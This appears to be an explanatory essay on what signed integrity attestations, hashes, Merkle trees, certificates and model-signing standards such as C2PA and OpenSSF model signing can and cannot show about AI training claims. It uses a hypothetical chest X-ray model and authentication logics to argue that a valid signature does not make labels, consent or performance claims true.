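# What integrity attestations can and cannot establish about AI training claims

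## Attestations, and the claims that are made with them

An attestation is a signed statement that a named thing, such as a file, a program, a training run or a finished AI model, has a particular property. The signer can attest to almost any property, for example that a file is the one its publisher released, that a certain program built it, or that a certain person reviewed it. In an integrity attestation, the signer states that data, code or model files are unaltered, or that someone ran a particular computation on them. AI developers use these statements to support claims about training, the process in which a program adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model reproduces the patterns in example data.

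Outsiders want these records because they cannot simply read a model's training data off its weights, so they depend on the developer's account, which is often poor. Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026), in *Tiny model, full provenance*, a post for the Apache Software Foundation, call the usual answer to a question about a model's data and licences "a shrug with a bibliography". Developers assemble their training data from dozens or hundreds of sources, and the licensing information is missing, wrong or impossible to verify. A signed record would at least give outsiders a statement that the developer has put its name to. How much more it would do depends on exactly what the developer signs.

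### The parts of an attestation

SLSA is a framework for securing software supply chains. Its page *Software attestations* defines an attestation as an authenticated statement about one or more software artifacts. Its parts include a subject, which identifies what the statement is about; a predicate, which is the statement itself; and a signature, which identifies who made it.

The subject carries a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents that in practice changes if the file changes. In-toto's *Statement layer specification*, which defines a widely used format for attestations, makes the subject's name optional and requires software to match subjects by hash alone. An attestation therefore still applies to a model file after someone renames it, but no longer applies if one weight changes, even if the name stays the same.

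The format does not restrict what a predicate can claim. SLSA's page recommends using an existing predicate type if one fits and inventing a new one otherwise. A developer can therefore sign "this model is safe" as easily as "this model was built with version 3.2 of our code".

Raw signing, an older practice, puts a signature directly on a file with no statement attached, so signer and recipient have to agree beforehand what the signature means, such as "we made this" or "this is fit for use". An attestation states the meaning explicitly, and the signature shows only who made the statement. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, therefore adds the phrase "as attested by identity A" to its claims in its guidance on signing machine-learning files. An organisation can then decide which identities to trust. In *Agentic process evidence*, a proposal for signed logs of what AI agents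 do, Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out that a valid signature shows neither that the claims are true nor that the signer included every relevant fact.

The attester is the person, organisation or device that makes and signs the attestation. The relying party is whoever decides what to believe or do based on it. The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document for internet engineers, uses "attester" more narrowly, typically for a device that has to show it is trustworthy. It also adds a verifier, who appraises the device's evidence. It compares one arrangement to the use of a passport. A citizen (the attester) shows a birth certificate to the passport agency (the verifier), receives a passport, and presents it at an immigration desk (the relying party). The officer at the desk never sees the birth certificate and relies on the agency to have checked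 it.

Statements about training often come from the developer itself. Unless someone arranges an outside check, the relying party receives only the developer's own signed statement.

People propose attesting to many kinds of claims. In April 2026, Data Leverage, a newsletter on the economics of data, suggested using signed records throughout the AI supply chain. In one of its examples, a doctor attests to having written a textbook chapter and agreed to its use in training a medical chatbot. In another, a doctor attests to having reviewed 100 of the chatbot's outputs and to believing that they meet the standard of care. Both would fit the format, but the second is a professional opinion, and its correctness doesn't depend on the properties of any file.

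### One sentence, six claims

To see how such claims differ, suppose a developer sells a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and tells hospitals, "We trained this model only on the 100,000 images in our named collection. Radiologists labelled them, the patients consented, and the model finds 95% of pneumonias." The developer publishes hashes of the images, labels, code and weights, and signs the whole statement. A hospital considering buying the model is the relying party.

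A hospital that acts on this attestation relies on at least six claims, all covered by one signature. Any of them could be false while others are true.

| Claim | What has to be so in the X-ray example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The files are unaltered | The files are bit for bit the ones that the developer hashed | Syntactic |
| A known party vouches for them | The developer, and nobody else, signed the statement | Syntactic |
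| This run produced this model | The stated code, working on these 100,000 images and no others, yielded these weights | In between |
| The labels are correct | The images marked "pneumonia" show patients who had pneumonia, and the others show patients who did not | Semantic |
| The consent is valid | The patients agreed to this use of their images, and understood what they were agreeing to | Semantic |
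| The model performs as stated | Among patients with pneumonia, the model flags about 95 in every 100 | Semantic |

The two syntactic claims concern bytes and keys. A computer can check whether the files are unaltered, whatever they contain, by hashing them again and comparing the results. It can also check the signature if the hospital knows whose key it is using. Companies already offer both checks. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the chipmaker signs every model in its NGC Catalog, an online library, so that users can confirm that NVIDIA published the model and that nobody has tampered with it. This covers the first two rows of the table.

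The semantic claims concern what the data mean and how they relate to the world. If the radiologists misread 10,000 of the images, no byte changes, so the hashes still match and the signature is still valid. The same is true if a thousand patients signed a consent form in a language they could not read. To discover either fault, someone has to consult a source outside the files, such as a second reading of the image, a laboratory result, the consent form or the patient.

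The claim that this run produced this model shares something with both groups. A training run is a past event, and comparing today's files with their hashes does not show that it happened, because a developer could publish any list of images next to any set of weights. But the run's inputs and outputs are all digital, and a computation connects them, so somebody with the data, the code and the settings could in principle repeat the run and see whether the same weights appear. The developer might also supply a proof of training, which is evidence that lets others check the run without repeating all of it. Neither method requires a radiologist's judgment. The word "only" adds another difficulty, because other images could have influenced the model indirectly, for instance through an earlier model whose weights served as the starting point.

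The developer's statements also fall short of the claims the hospital needs. The developer stated that radiologists labelled the images, but not that they labelled them correctly. It stated that patients consented, which could be an honest report of 100,000 signatures on a defective form. Even if every signed statement were true, the hospital would still have to infer for itself that the labels were correct and the consent was valid.

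### Which training claims developers propose to sign

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a software gate that checks signed claims before an organisation admits a model or dataset into its trusted systems. The gate allows the item, blocks it, or holds it in quarantine for a person to examine. The authors list six kinds of training claim:

- data lineage: which datasets the developer used, in which versions, and how the developer sampled from them;
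- code lineage: the training scripts, their configuration and the exact revisions of the code;
- dependencies and environment: the software libraries and the system image on which the code ran;
- hyperparameters: settings such as the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and the random seeds;
- compute context: the type of processor, with the versions of its drivers and tools;
- run metadata: start and end times, a checksum of the logs, and hashes of the output files.

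The developer signs these claims and binds them to the hash of the model file, so nobody can pass them off as a description of another model.

For the X-ray model, such a record would support the first three claims well. It would identify the exact files, name the signer, and document much of what someone would need to attempt the run again. The list does not include correct labels, valid consent or performance. The data-lineage entry would identify the 100,000 images and their version, but it would be just as complete if every label were wrong. A separate list of release claims includes an evaluation summary, which touches on performance. A model could pass the minimal checks intended there, such as sanity tests and tests that an update has broken nothing, and still miss half the pneumonia cases.

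This reflects the paper's purpose more than an oversight. Tan and colleagues chose claims that a developer can record and bind to a run and a file, and they aim to stop an attacker who swaps files, forges their history or hides malicious code in them. They acknowledge that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor, a harmful behaviour triggered by a rare input. Their short position paper includes a plan for testing the gate but no results yet. The word "verifiable" in its subtitle should be read narrowly, because cryptography lets the recipient verify only that the claims belong to this exact file. Since the predicate is open, a developer could add an entry reading "labels correct", and it would be bound to the file just as securely even if the labels were wrong.

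Some designers of provenance systems make this distinction themselves. C2PA's *Content Credentials* is a technical standard for recording the origin and editing of photographs and other media. Under one of its principles, the specifications should determine only whether the assertions belong to the media file, have the correct form and are free from tampering, not whether the provenance data are good or bad.

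### Older versions of the distinction

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper about the memories of AI agents, states in logical notation that an authenticated claim is not necessarily true. It adds that lacking the required support does not make a claim false, so an unsigned statement about the X-ray model might be accurate. Accountants and archivists used much the same distinction long before AI models existed.

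In April 1987, David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a model of data integrity based on business practice. Until then, computer security had concentrated on keeping secrets, as armed forces require. A bank or a warehouse also needs its records to be right. Clark and Wilson distinguished internal consistency, which means that data agree with one another, from external consistency, which means that they agree with the world outside the computer.

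The standard example, a stockroom, appears in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989), the proceedings of a workshop on the model, edited for the United States standards agency. To check an inventory system, staff first balance the records against each other, which can succeed even if every bin is empty. Then someone goes into the stockroom and counts what is in the bins.

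Clark and Wilson conceded in their comments on the workshop that the second test is hard to fit into a formal model, because the counting happens outside the computer. They approached it indirectly, by separating duties. If one person requests goods, another orders them, a third records their arrival and a fourth authorises payment, none of them alone can easily make false books balance. A working group added that the separation is stronger when people reach the same result by different methods than when two people repeat the same step. By that standard, comparing one radiologist's reading of an X-ray with a laboratory test is a stronger check on a label than having two radiologists read the same X-ray.

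The working group also saw that "the world" a record is checked against needs a limit. A keypunch operator, who typed figures from paper into a machine, was checked on whether the typed figures matched the paper, not on whether the paper was right. An X-ray label can pass the same kind of check even if the radiologist was mistaken about the lung, as long as the file records exactly what the radiologist decided.

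Clark and Wilson doubted how far their model applied to data that have no outside counterpart. A weather or election forecast, for example, cannot be checked against anything until the event happens. The developer's 95% is partly a forecast, because the hospital will read it as a promise about future patients, although the developer measured it, if at all, on past ones.

Archivists draw the same distinction. In *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), the archival scholar Luciana Duranti defined a record as authentic when it is the document it is presented as, and as reliable when people can treat it as the fact for which it is evidence. For example, an official can treat the holder of a reliable certificate of citizenship as a citizen without further inquiry. Duranti contrasts this with an electronic message written in no set form and under no set procedure. An electronic seal or time stamp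 makes that message an authentic record but does not make it more reliable.

Clark and Wilson's remedy was to send somebody to look at the bins, while Duranti's depends on how the record was created. A record is reliable when it is complete, usually with a date and a signature, and was produced by a controlled procedure. Its users need to know that whoever made it was competent, had a duty to get it right or a direct interest in doing so, and made it reasonably soon after the event. When a record is both reliable and authentic, people may presume that its contents are true, but this does not prove that they are.

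Duranti also complained that the makers of electronic records were investing in seals and time stamps while the writing of the records had become sloppier than ever before. The X-ray labels could have the same problem. If a tired trainee typed them in at midnight and the developer hashed the file the next morning, the labels are authentic from then on, but no more reliable than when the trainee typed them. The hospital would have to ask who labelled the images, under what instructions, how soon after the examination, and whether anyone stood to lose by a mistake, because the hash contains none of this information.

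## What a hash and a signature show

Before the X-ray developer can sign a statement about its 100,000 images, it needs a single hash that represents all of them. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters.

### Hashing one file, then a whole dataset

There are far more possible files than 256-bit values, so some different files must share a hash, which is called a collision. Matching hashes show that two files are identical only on the assumption that nobody can find a collision in practice. The best general method is to hash file after file until two results agree. For SHA-256 this takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make. Particular functions can turn out to be weaker. Researchers published collisions for MD5 in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017, when many systems already depended on both.

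The hospital needs a stronger hash function if it distrusts the developer than if it distrusts only outsiders. An outsider who wants to replace a published X-ray must find a second file that matches an existing hash. A dishonest developer has an easier task because it can prepare both files itself. It could then show auditors a clean dataset and train on another with the same hash. An ordinary computer can find an MD5 collision (two files with the same hash) in seconds, but nobody has a practical way to match the MD5 hash of a file that someone else chose.

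The developer could join all the images and labels into one huge file and hash that. Anyone who wanted to check a single X-ray would then need the other 99,999 as well. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing in pairs. Take four records, each consisting of an image and its label, and write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values end to end. The steps are:

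- h₁ = H(record 1), and likewise h₂, h₃ and h₄;
- h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄);
- root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄).

The developer publishes only the root. To show that record 3 belongs to the dataset, it sends the hospital that record with h₄ and h₁₂. The hospital computes h₃, then h₃₄, then the root, and compares the result with the published value. The number of hashes the developer must send grows slowly with the size of the dataset. For 100,000 records, the tree needs 17 rounds of pairing, so 17 hashes of 32 bytes each (544 bytes in total) are enough to check any one record.

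If finding hash collisions is infeasible, no one can change a record or move it within the tree without changing the root. A successful check shows that a particular record is in the tree. The hospital learns nothing from the check about the records it has not seen, or about whether any model was trained on them.

Publishing hashes can also reveal more than the developer intends. If each label were hashed separately in the tree, anyone with a label's hash could hash "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" and see which matched. Designers prevent this by adding a secret random value to each record before hashing it.

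### A wrong label and its correction

A label that was wrong before hashing passes every later check. Suppose a radiologist notices that image 4,217 has such a label and corrects it. The correction changes the record's hash and every hash above it, up to the root, so verification fails. The hospital cannot distinguish this correction, from the hashes alone, from an attack that changed a correct label to a wrong one.

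The developer can fix this by publishing a new root and signing it as version 2 of the dataset. The old attestation remains valid for version 1, and the hospital may still need it because the model was trained on version 1, including the file with the wrong label. An investigator needs that file to find out what the training data contained.

### Tying the hash to a key, and the key to a name

Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone does not show who published it. To sign the root, the developer generates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. A signing program uses the private key and the message, here the root, to produce a signature. A checking program then uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the message. Most signing programs sign a hash of the message, so if two files have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

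Nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a valid digital signature on a new message, even after seeing many genuine ones. This guarantee depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve and on the key staying secret.

The mathematical assumption came into question in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any signature schemes are affected. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which include signature schemes. A developer whose attestation has to last for years has good reason to use one of these newer schemes. If an older scheme fails, anyone could forge the developer's signature, and a genuine old signature would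 be convincing only if other evidence showed that it predated the failure.

A more ordinary problem is that someone else may get hold of the key. According to attestation guidance from C2PA, the coalition behind the Content Credentials standard, a well-formed signature demonstrates that the signer had access to the key. To conclude that a particular company signed, the relying party must also assume that nobody else could use the company's key. A similar problem arises when a package registry signs whatever its users upload. The programmer Andrew Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a release uploaded with a stolen login token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

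A public key is also just a number, with no name attached. A certificate is a signed statement in which an organisation called a certificate authority links a key to a person, company or device. Another authority may vouch for the first, and the chain ends at a root authority that the relying party already accepts. C2PA maintains a list of approved authorities that all its checking programs must recognise. A valid chain shows that an accepted authority linked this key to this name, but the name is reliable only if the authority verified the applicant's identity and protected its own keys. If a careless authority gave an impostor a certificate in the X-ray developer's name, the impostor's signatures would pass every check.

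Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces the danger from stolen keys by making certificates expire quickly. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training program proves its identity through a login service and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, so a company can discover that an insider has signed a model in its name if someone reads the log. This arrangement depends heavily on the login and on Sigstore's own software. *No, not RSA-2048*, a notice from the software-security company Chainguard, describes a Sigstore flaw that let a thief turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

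### Dates, checks and revocation

A developer can set its computer's clock to any date, so the signing date it reports is weak evidence. It can instead send the hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time and signs the two together. If the authority's clock is right and its key is safe, the timestamp shows that the data existed by that time. It doesn't show how much earlier the data was created, so a dataset with a timestamp of 1 March could contain labels from 2019 or from five minutes before the timestamp.

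Timestamps also matter because certificates expire. Anyone who checks a signature after the expiry date needs to know whether the signer made it before then.

If someone steals a private key, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate, declaring it invalid before it expires. The checking program then has to find out about the revocation, either by downloading a list of all revoked certificates or by asking the authority about the one it is checking. Some designers avoid asking the authority because doing so reveals which certificate someone is checking.

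A full check of the X-ray developer's statement means recomputing the hashes, testing the signature, following the certificates to an accepted root, comparing the dates and checking for revocation. If the program skips the revocation check, it can keep accepting a thief's signatures even after the key is known to be stolen.

### The camera that signed a picture it had not taken

C2PA combines all these parts in a system people already use, so its failures are useful evidence of how such systems work in practice. C2PA suggests that training datasets and models would benefit from the same kind of protection.

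In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA credentials to its Z6 III camera in a firmware update, as a beta feature. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had found that in one shooting mode the camera would accept images it had not captured and sign the result as its own, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported. He first used a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!", and a public checking tool accepted the signed picture. Later that September, he got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*.

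The signature on the pug picture was valid. The camera had signed exactly those bytes with a key that Nikon had certified, and nobody had altered them since. But the picture was not a photograph taken by that camera. Horshack did not need to break the cryptography, because Nikon had treated a camera's signature as showing that the camera took the picture, and in one shooting mode the camera could sign a picture it had not taken. An X-ray machine with its own signing key would have the same fault if it could import an image from elsewhere and sign it as a new scan.

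Nikon suspended the service and invalidated every certificate it had issued for it. This was the right remedy, but it also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong. Nikon told all its customers that they could no longer use the credentials on their existing pictures as proof of origin.

The remedy was also incomplete. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reported that cameras that had not since connected to Nikon's online service kept signing pictures. Verification tools also did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack turned that check on, the pictures failed, as they should have. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* noted in August 2026 that the service was still disabled.

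A camera that signs only its own photographs can still sign a photograph of a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* therefore adds a depth check, meant to show that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat display. The check measures something about the scene, which a signature cannot do.

### An outside analysis of C2PA

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) examines the standard as a whole, including version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators (the programs that check credentials), and version 0.1 of the conformance programme, through which C2PA certifies products. It also presents the first formal analysis of the core protocols, a systematic mathematical search for ways an exchange can go wrong.

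They tested C2PA against five goals. Two are C2PA's own claims, that validators can detect tampering with the credentials and with the protected parts of the file. The team added three that they consider essential: the camera and validator should agree on the timestamp, conforming validators should agree with one another, and a validator should detect a change to any part of the file. They concluded that C2PA meets none of the five, including the two it claims to meet.

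The handling of revocation is the most serious defect, because it undermines all five goals. The specification makes the revocation check optional for privacy reasons, and it allows only online queries, not downloadable lists. The team reply that the check is indispensable and that lists would protect privacy better. A validator that skips the check will accept anything signed with a stolen key. They illustrate this with an AI image signed by Horshack's Nikon. More than six months after the revocation, Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit, another conforming validator, reported it as invalid. Neither showed that there had been a revocation. The team date the revocation to November 2025, although PetaPixel had reported it in September.

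C2PA timestamps had a different weakness. The timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues could therefore replace an image's timestamp, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. For a training dataset, the equivalent would be a valid signature with a date that someone else had chosen.

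The specification also lets a device leave some bytes unprotected, so that a photographer can later delete private details such as the location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stored location data in these unprotected bytes. The team inserted a false location, and a conforming validator displayed it without a warning. They suggest using additional signatures to handle such deletions instead.

Some genuine files, by contrast, stopped passing validation. An unaltered image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later. The team attributes such failures partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a credential that becomes unverifiable within a year is of little use for those records.

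The conformance programme would not have caught these faults. Its certificates were based largely on what companies reported about their own products. The programme did not examine source code or how a product worked, and it set no security requirements for validators.

C2PA and Google have responded in part. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, though they do not list these in their summary. Before issuing a certificate to a Pixel, Google also checks that the phone is genuine and how recently it received security updates. But the main defects remained. The team still list optional revocation checks and replaceable timestamps among the problems of versions 2.2 to 2.4, and they found that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

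The team advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. This advice is well supported, because they demonstrated several of the faults on real files with public tools, and Horshack had found the revocation problem independently. They call the underlying cryptography "battle tested", and the faults arose from how C2PA combined the parts.

### Registering a model's hash

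Some designers store hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries nobody can change without others noticing. *Attestream* (Oda, 2026) applies this to companies that sell a steady stream of training data, such as daily sensor readings. After each delivery, the buyer must register the hash of a model trained on the data by a deadline, or a program on the ledger blocks the next delivery. The ledger accumulates a signed history that links each batch of data to the models said to come from it.

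Oda acknowledges that the program verifies only that the buyer registered a hash, not that the hash belongs to a model trained on the data. A buyer who had trained nothing could register the hash of an unrelated photograph and keep receiving deliveries. At the prices Oda assumes, each false entry would cost about 3.5 US cents on one of the cheaper kinds of ledger. But the false report would be in the buyer's name, and a seller whose contract allowed spot checks could demand to see the model. Oda therefore presents the scheme as an incentive to report honestly, not as proof of training.

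### Model signing in 2026

AI developers now have a common way to sign their models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published its model-signing format in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature over a list of hashes, which can cover weights, configuration files and datasets together. The format uses an in-toto statement to tie each file to its hash. Sigstore can supply the identity, certificate and public log, but developers can use their own keys instead.

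The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) recommends the format. In its view, signing each file separately would make checking harder and could let the parts of a model become inconsistent with each other. It advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. It also advises users to check the files just before loading them.

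Several large publishers now sign models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company began signing models in March 2025. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the Command models it hosts on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. IBM signs its Granite models but still labels the feature experimental. Signature checking has lagged behind signing. Operators who download models to their servers still have to enforce signature checks by hand, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026).

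Signed statements about training data are further from common use, because most publishers do not name their data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% listed their training datasets in the field provided, which leaves the rest with no claim in that field to sign.

Even when a developer signs its weights, users often run a different file. To fit a model onto an ordinary computer, someone, usually a third party, compresses it by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization). The original signature does not cover the compressed file. Whoever made that file can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this new signature shows only where the file came from. Someone who had inserted a backdoor could also produce a valid signature.

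An outsider could check a compressed file against the original model by repeating the compression and comparing hashes, if the publisher had recorded enough to do so. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. None recorded the software environment used to make the files, so none passed their test. In a trial on four collections, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the files in the most common compressed format from the published details alone. When they supplied two kinds of missing setting, they recreated seven of the eight target files, bit for bit, on one common type of processor. A hospital that runs a compressed copy of the X-ray model would need those settings before it could use the developer's signature to check its copy.

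## Why a valid signature does not make a statement true

If the X-ray developer's statement passes all these checks, the hospital knows who made it and that nobody has altered its text. The hospital needs further premises to conclude that the labels are correct, and a small logic from the late 1980s shows which ones.

### Three rules for believing a message

In *A Logic of Authentication* (1989), Burrows, Abadi and Needham set out rules for what someone may believe after receiving a message. They wanted to find mistakes in authentication protocols, which two computers use to check that they are communicating with each other and not with an intruder. Many published protocols had security flaws.

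In the logic, P and Q are principals, which can be people, computers or services, and X is a statement. "P believes X" means, among other things, that P may act as though X is true, so "believes" can apply to a computer. Three rules lead from a signed message to a belief in its contents.

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Message meaning | P believes K is Q's public key, and P sees {X}K⁻¹ | P believes (Q said X) |
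| Nonce verification | P believes fresh(X), and P believes (Q said X) | P believes (Q believes X) |
| Jurisdiction | P believes (Q controls X), and P believes (Q believes X) | P believes X |

Here {X}K⁻¹ is the statement X signed with the private key that matches K. Under the first rule, a hospital that knows the developer's public key and receives a validly signed statement may believe that the developer once said it, though the signature alone does not show when.

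A statement is fresh if nobody sent it before the current exchange began. The sender usually shows this by including a nonce, which is a timestamp or a number used only once. Under the second rule, if the statement is fresh and the developer said it, the hospital may believe that the developer believes it now.

"Q controls X" means that Q is an authority on X, so P should trust Q about X. In the paper's example, other computers trust the server that generates encryption keys about whether a key is good. Under the third rule, if the developer is an authority on the labels and believes they are correct, the hospital may believe this too.

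The first rule relies mostly on cryptography. The second lets us infer what the developer believes from what it said, which is safe only if the developer is honest. Burrows and colleagues defined "said" so that whoever sends X believes X at the time, and they stated that they made no attempt to deal with untrustworthy principals. The third rule lets us infer what is true from what the developer believes, which is safe only if the developer is competent on that subject.

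A developer breaks the second rule if it signs knowing that its labels are bad, and the third if it sincerely trusts careless radiologists. The signature is valid in both cases, and checking hashes, keys or certificates cannot reveal either fault.

A published attestation is also not fresh in the strict sense, because the developer signed it months ago and has shown it to other customers. The developer may have found the wrong label on image 4,217 since then. The hospital could send the developer a random number and ask it to sign the statement again with the number included. A signed reply would show that the developer still stood by the statement, but the labels could be wrong anyway.

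### Removing the assumption of honesty

In *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*, Abadi and Tuttle (1991) argued that it was not reasonable to assume honesty. Some protocols require a computer to forward messages that it may not believe. Honesty is also hard to define, because the same protocol can count as honest in one environment and not in another.

They therefore replaced the second and third rules. In the new version, "Q says X" means that Q has sent X during the current exchange:

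- if X is fresh and Q said X, then Q says X;
- if Q controls X and Q says X, then X is true.

Nobody has to work out what Q believes any more, and Abadi and Tuttle conclude that the logic no longer needs honesty. But a factual claim like the developer's still depends on honesty, because "Q controls X" now has to mean that X is true whenever Q says it, which requires Q to be competent and honest. A developer that lies about its labels is not an authority on them in this sense.

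Their version also lets a principal mark a message as forwarded, to pass on someone else's statement without asserting it. If the principal marks a message it never received, the logic treats the statement as the principal's own. A developer that invented radiologists' reports and marked them as forwarded would be responsible for their contents.

### What "says" and "controls" add

Two years later, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, turned the new idea into a definition. They wrote "A controls s" as short for

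(A says s) ⊃ s

where ⊃ means "implies". From "A says s" alone, nothing follows about s. In his slides, Abadi, in *Calculi for Access Control*, separates the two questions involved: who says s, and is A trusted on s? A signature helps with the first.

A key is linked to its owner by a relation called "speaks for". If key K speaks for the developer, any statement signed with K counts as the developer's. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, add that any principal may appoint another to speak for it. They reason that this gives the principal little new power, since it could have made the same statements itself. The developer can therefore give its training server a key, and statements the server signs will count as the developer's. The hospital then knows that a statement comes from the developer, but it still has to decide whether to trust the developer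 on the subject.

In one of Abadi's examples, B is trusted on whether to delete file 1 but has no authority over file 2. A, who speaks for B, says in a single message that both files are good to delete. The logic lets us conclude that file 1 is good to delete, but nothing about file 2. In the same way, the developer's one signature gives the hospital six statements of the form "the developer says", and each needs its own "controls" statement.

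The logic was designed for requests to use files and other resources. Lampson and colleagues wanted commands to be true or false like other statements, so they interpreted "read file foo" as "it would be a good thing to read file foo". A file's owner can make Alice an authority on that statement by putting her on a list of permitted users. A hospital can also list the developer as a party it trusts about X-ray labels, but this does not make the labels correct, because the hospital can be mistaken about who is an authority on a factual claim.

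Technical standards leave the recipient to decide whether to accept a signed claim. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley et al., 2024) describes a format for digital versions of documents such as driving licences and degrees, and distinguishes verification from validation. Verification establishes that a credential is authentic and current. In validation, the recipient decides whether a claim is good enough for its purposes. Recipients trust particular issuers for particular claims, and the specification does not cover how they should choose which issuers to trust. The World Wide Web Consortium has since made the format a standard (Biometric Update, *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*).

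### Who is an authority on each of the six claims?

For the claim that the files are unaltered, the hospital does not need an authority, because it can check the hashes itself.

The certificate authority establishes whose key signed a statement. Once the key's owner is known, a valid signature is enough to show that the owner vouches for the statement, because to vouch for a statement is to put one's name to it.

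The developer carried out the run, so it is well placed to know whether this run produced this model. The same is true of nearly everything on Tan and colleagues' list of training claims, such as the random seeds and the type of processor. The hospital's doubt is mostly about honesty, because the developer earns more if buyers believe it. The word "only" also raises a question of competence, because the developer may not know which images went into an earlier model it started from. A blockchain record of the data's history would solve neither problem, because it does not prove what the training set contained, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out.

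The developer is an authority on which labels the radiologists entered, but not on whether those labels are correct. The radiologists know more about that, but a radiologist "controls" a label only if every patient she marks as having pneumonia has it, and no radiologist is that accurate. The calculus also allows joint authority, where A and B together control a statement that neither controls alone. The hospital could use this to accept a label only when a radiologist and a laboratory test agree, which would reduce errors but not eliminate them.

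A patient is an authority on whether she agreed to the use of her image. The hospital, however, hears about her agreement from the developer, which probably heard about it from a clinic. In the notation, the developer says that the clinic says that the patient says "I agree". Lampson and colleagues note that when A quotes B, B may never have said it, because A "could be mistaken or lying". The hospital must therefore trust both the clinic and the developer to report correctly. Neither the patient nor the developer is an authority on whether the agreement is legally valid.

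Nobody can say with authority how often the model will find pneumonia in the hospital's future patients, though the developer may know what it measured on its own test images. Even a complete and honest account of the training data would not settle the question, because the training procedure and computing environment also affect how a model behaves (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). Trusted hardware has a similar limit. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes using it to show that a funding body scored applications with the approved model, but acknowledges that a badly trained model would pass this check every time and still produce poor evaluations. The hospital would learn more by testing the X-ray model on its own patients.

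### The same point in probabilities

The definition of "controls" allows no errors, so almost no human source meets it. In practice the hospital has to rely on sources that are usually right, and probability describes such sources better.

Imagine 1,000 datasets like the developer's. In 800 of them the labels are right, meaning accurate enough to meet the standard the developer states, and in the other 200 they are wrong. The hospital cannot tell which kind it has, so it begins with a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, that the labels are right. Evidence changes the odds according to a simple rule:

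new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the labels are right, divided by the probability of seeing it if they are wrong.

If all 1,000 developers sign and every signature is valid, a valid signature is equally likely whether the labels are right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Of the 1,000 signed datasets, 800 have the right labels, so the hospital's probability that the labels are right stays at 0.80.

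Now suppose an independent team relabels a sample of the images and compares its labels with the developer's. This test passes 95% of correctly labeled datasets and 10% of incorrectly labeled ones. Out of 800 correctly labeled datasets, 760 pass, and out of 200 incorrectly labeled ones, 20 pass. A dataset that passes therefore has a probability of 760/780, or about 0.97, of being correctly labeled. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, which raises the odds from 4 to 38. If the dataset fails, the probability falls to 40/220, or about 0.18.

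A valid signature is stronger evidence that labels are correct when tampering may have caused some of the errors. Suppose that in 50 of the 200 bad datasets, someone changed the labels after the developer signed them. The signature check rejects those 50, which raises the probability that a dataset that passes has correct labels to 800/950, or about 0.84. The other 150 bad datasets still pass because their labels were already wrong when the developer signed them.

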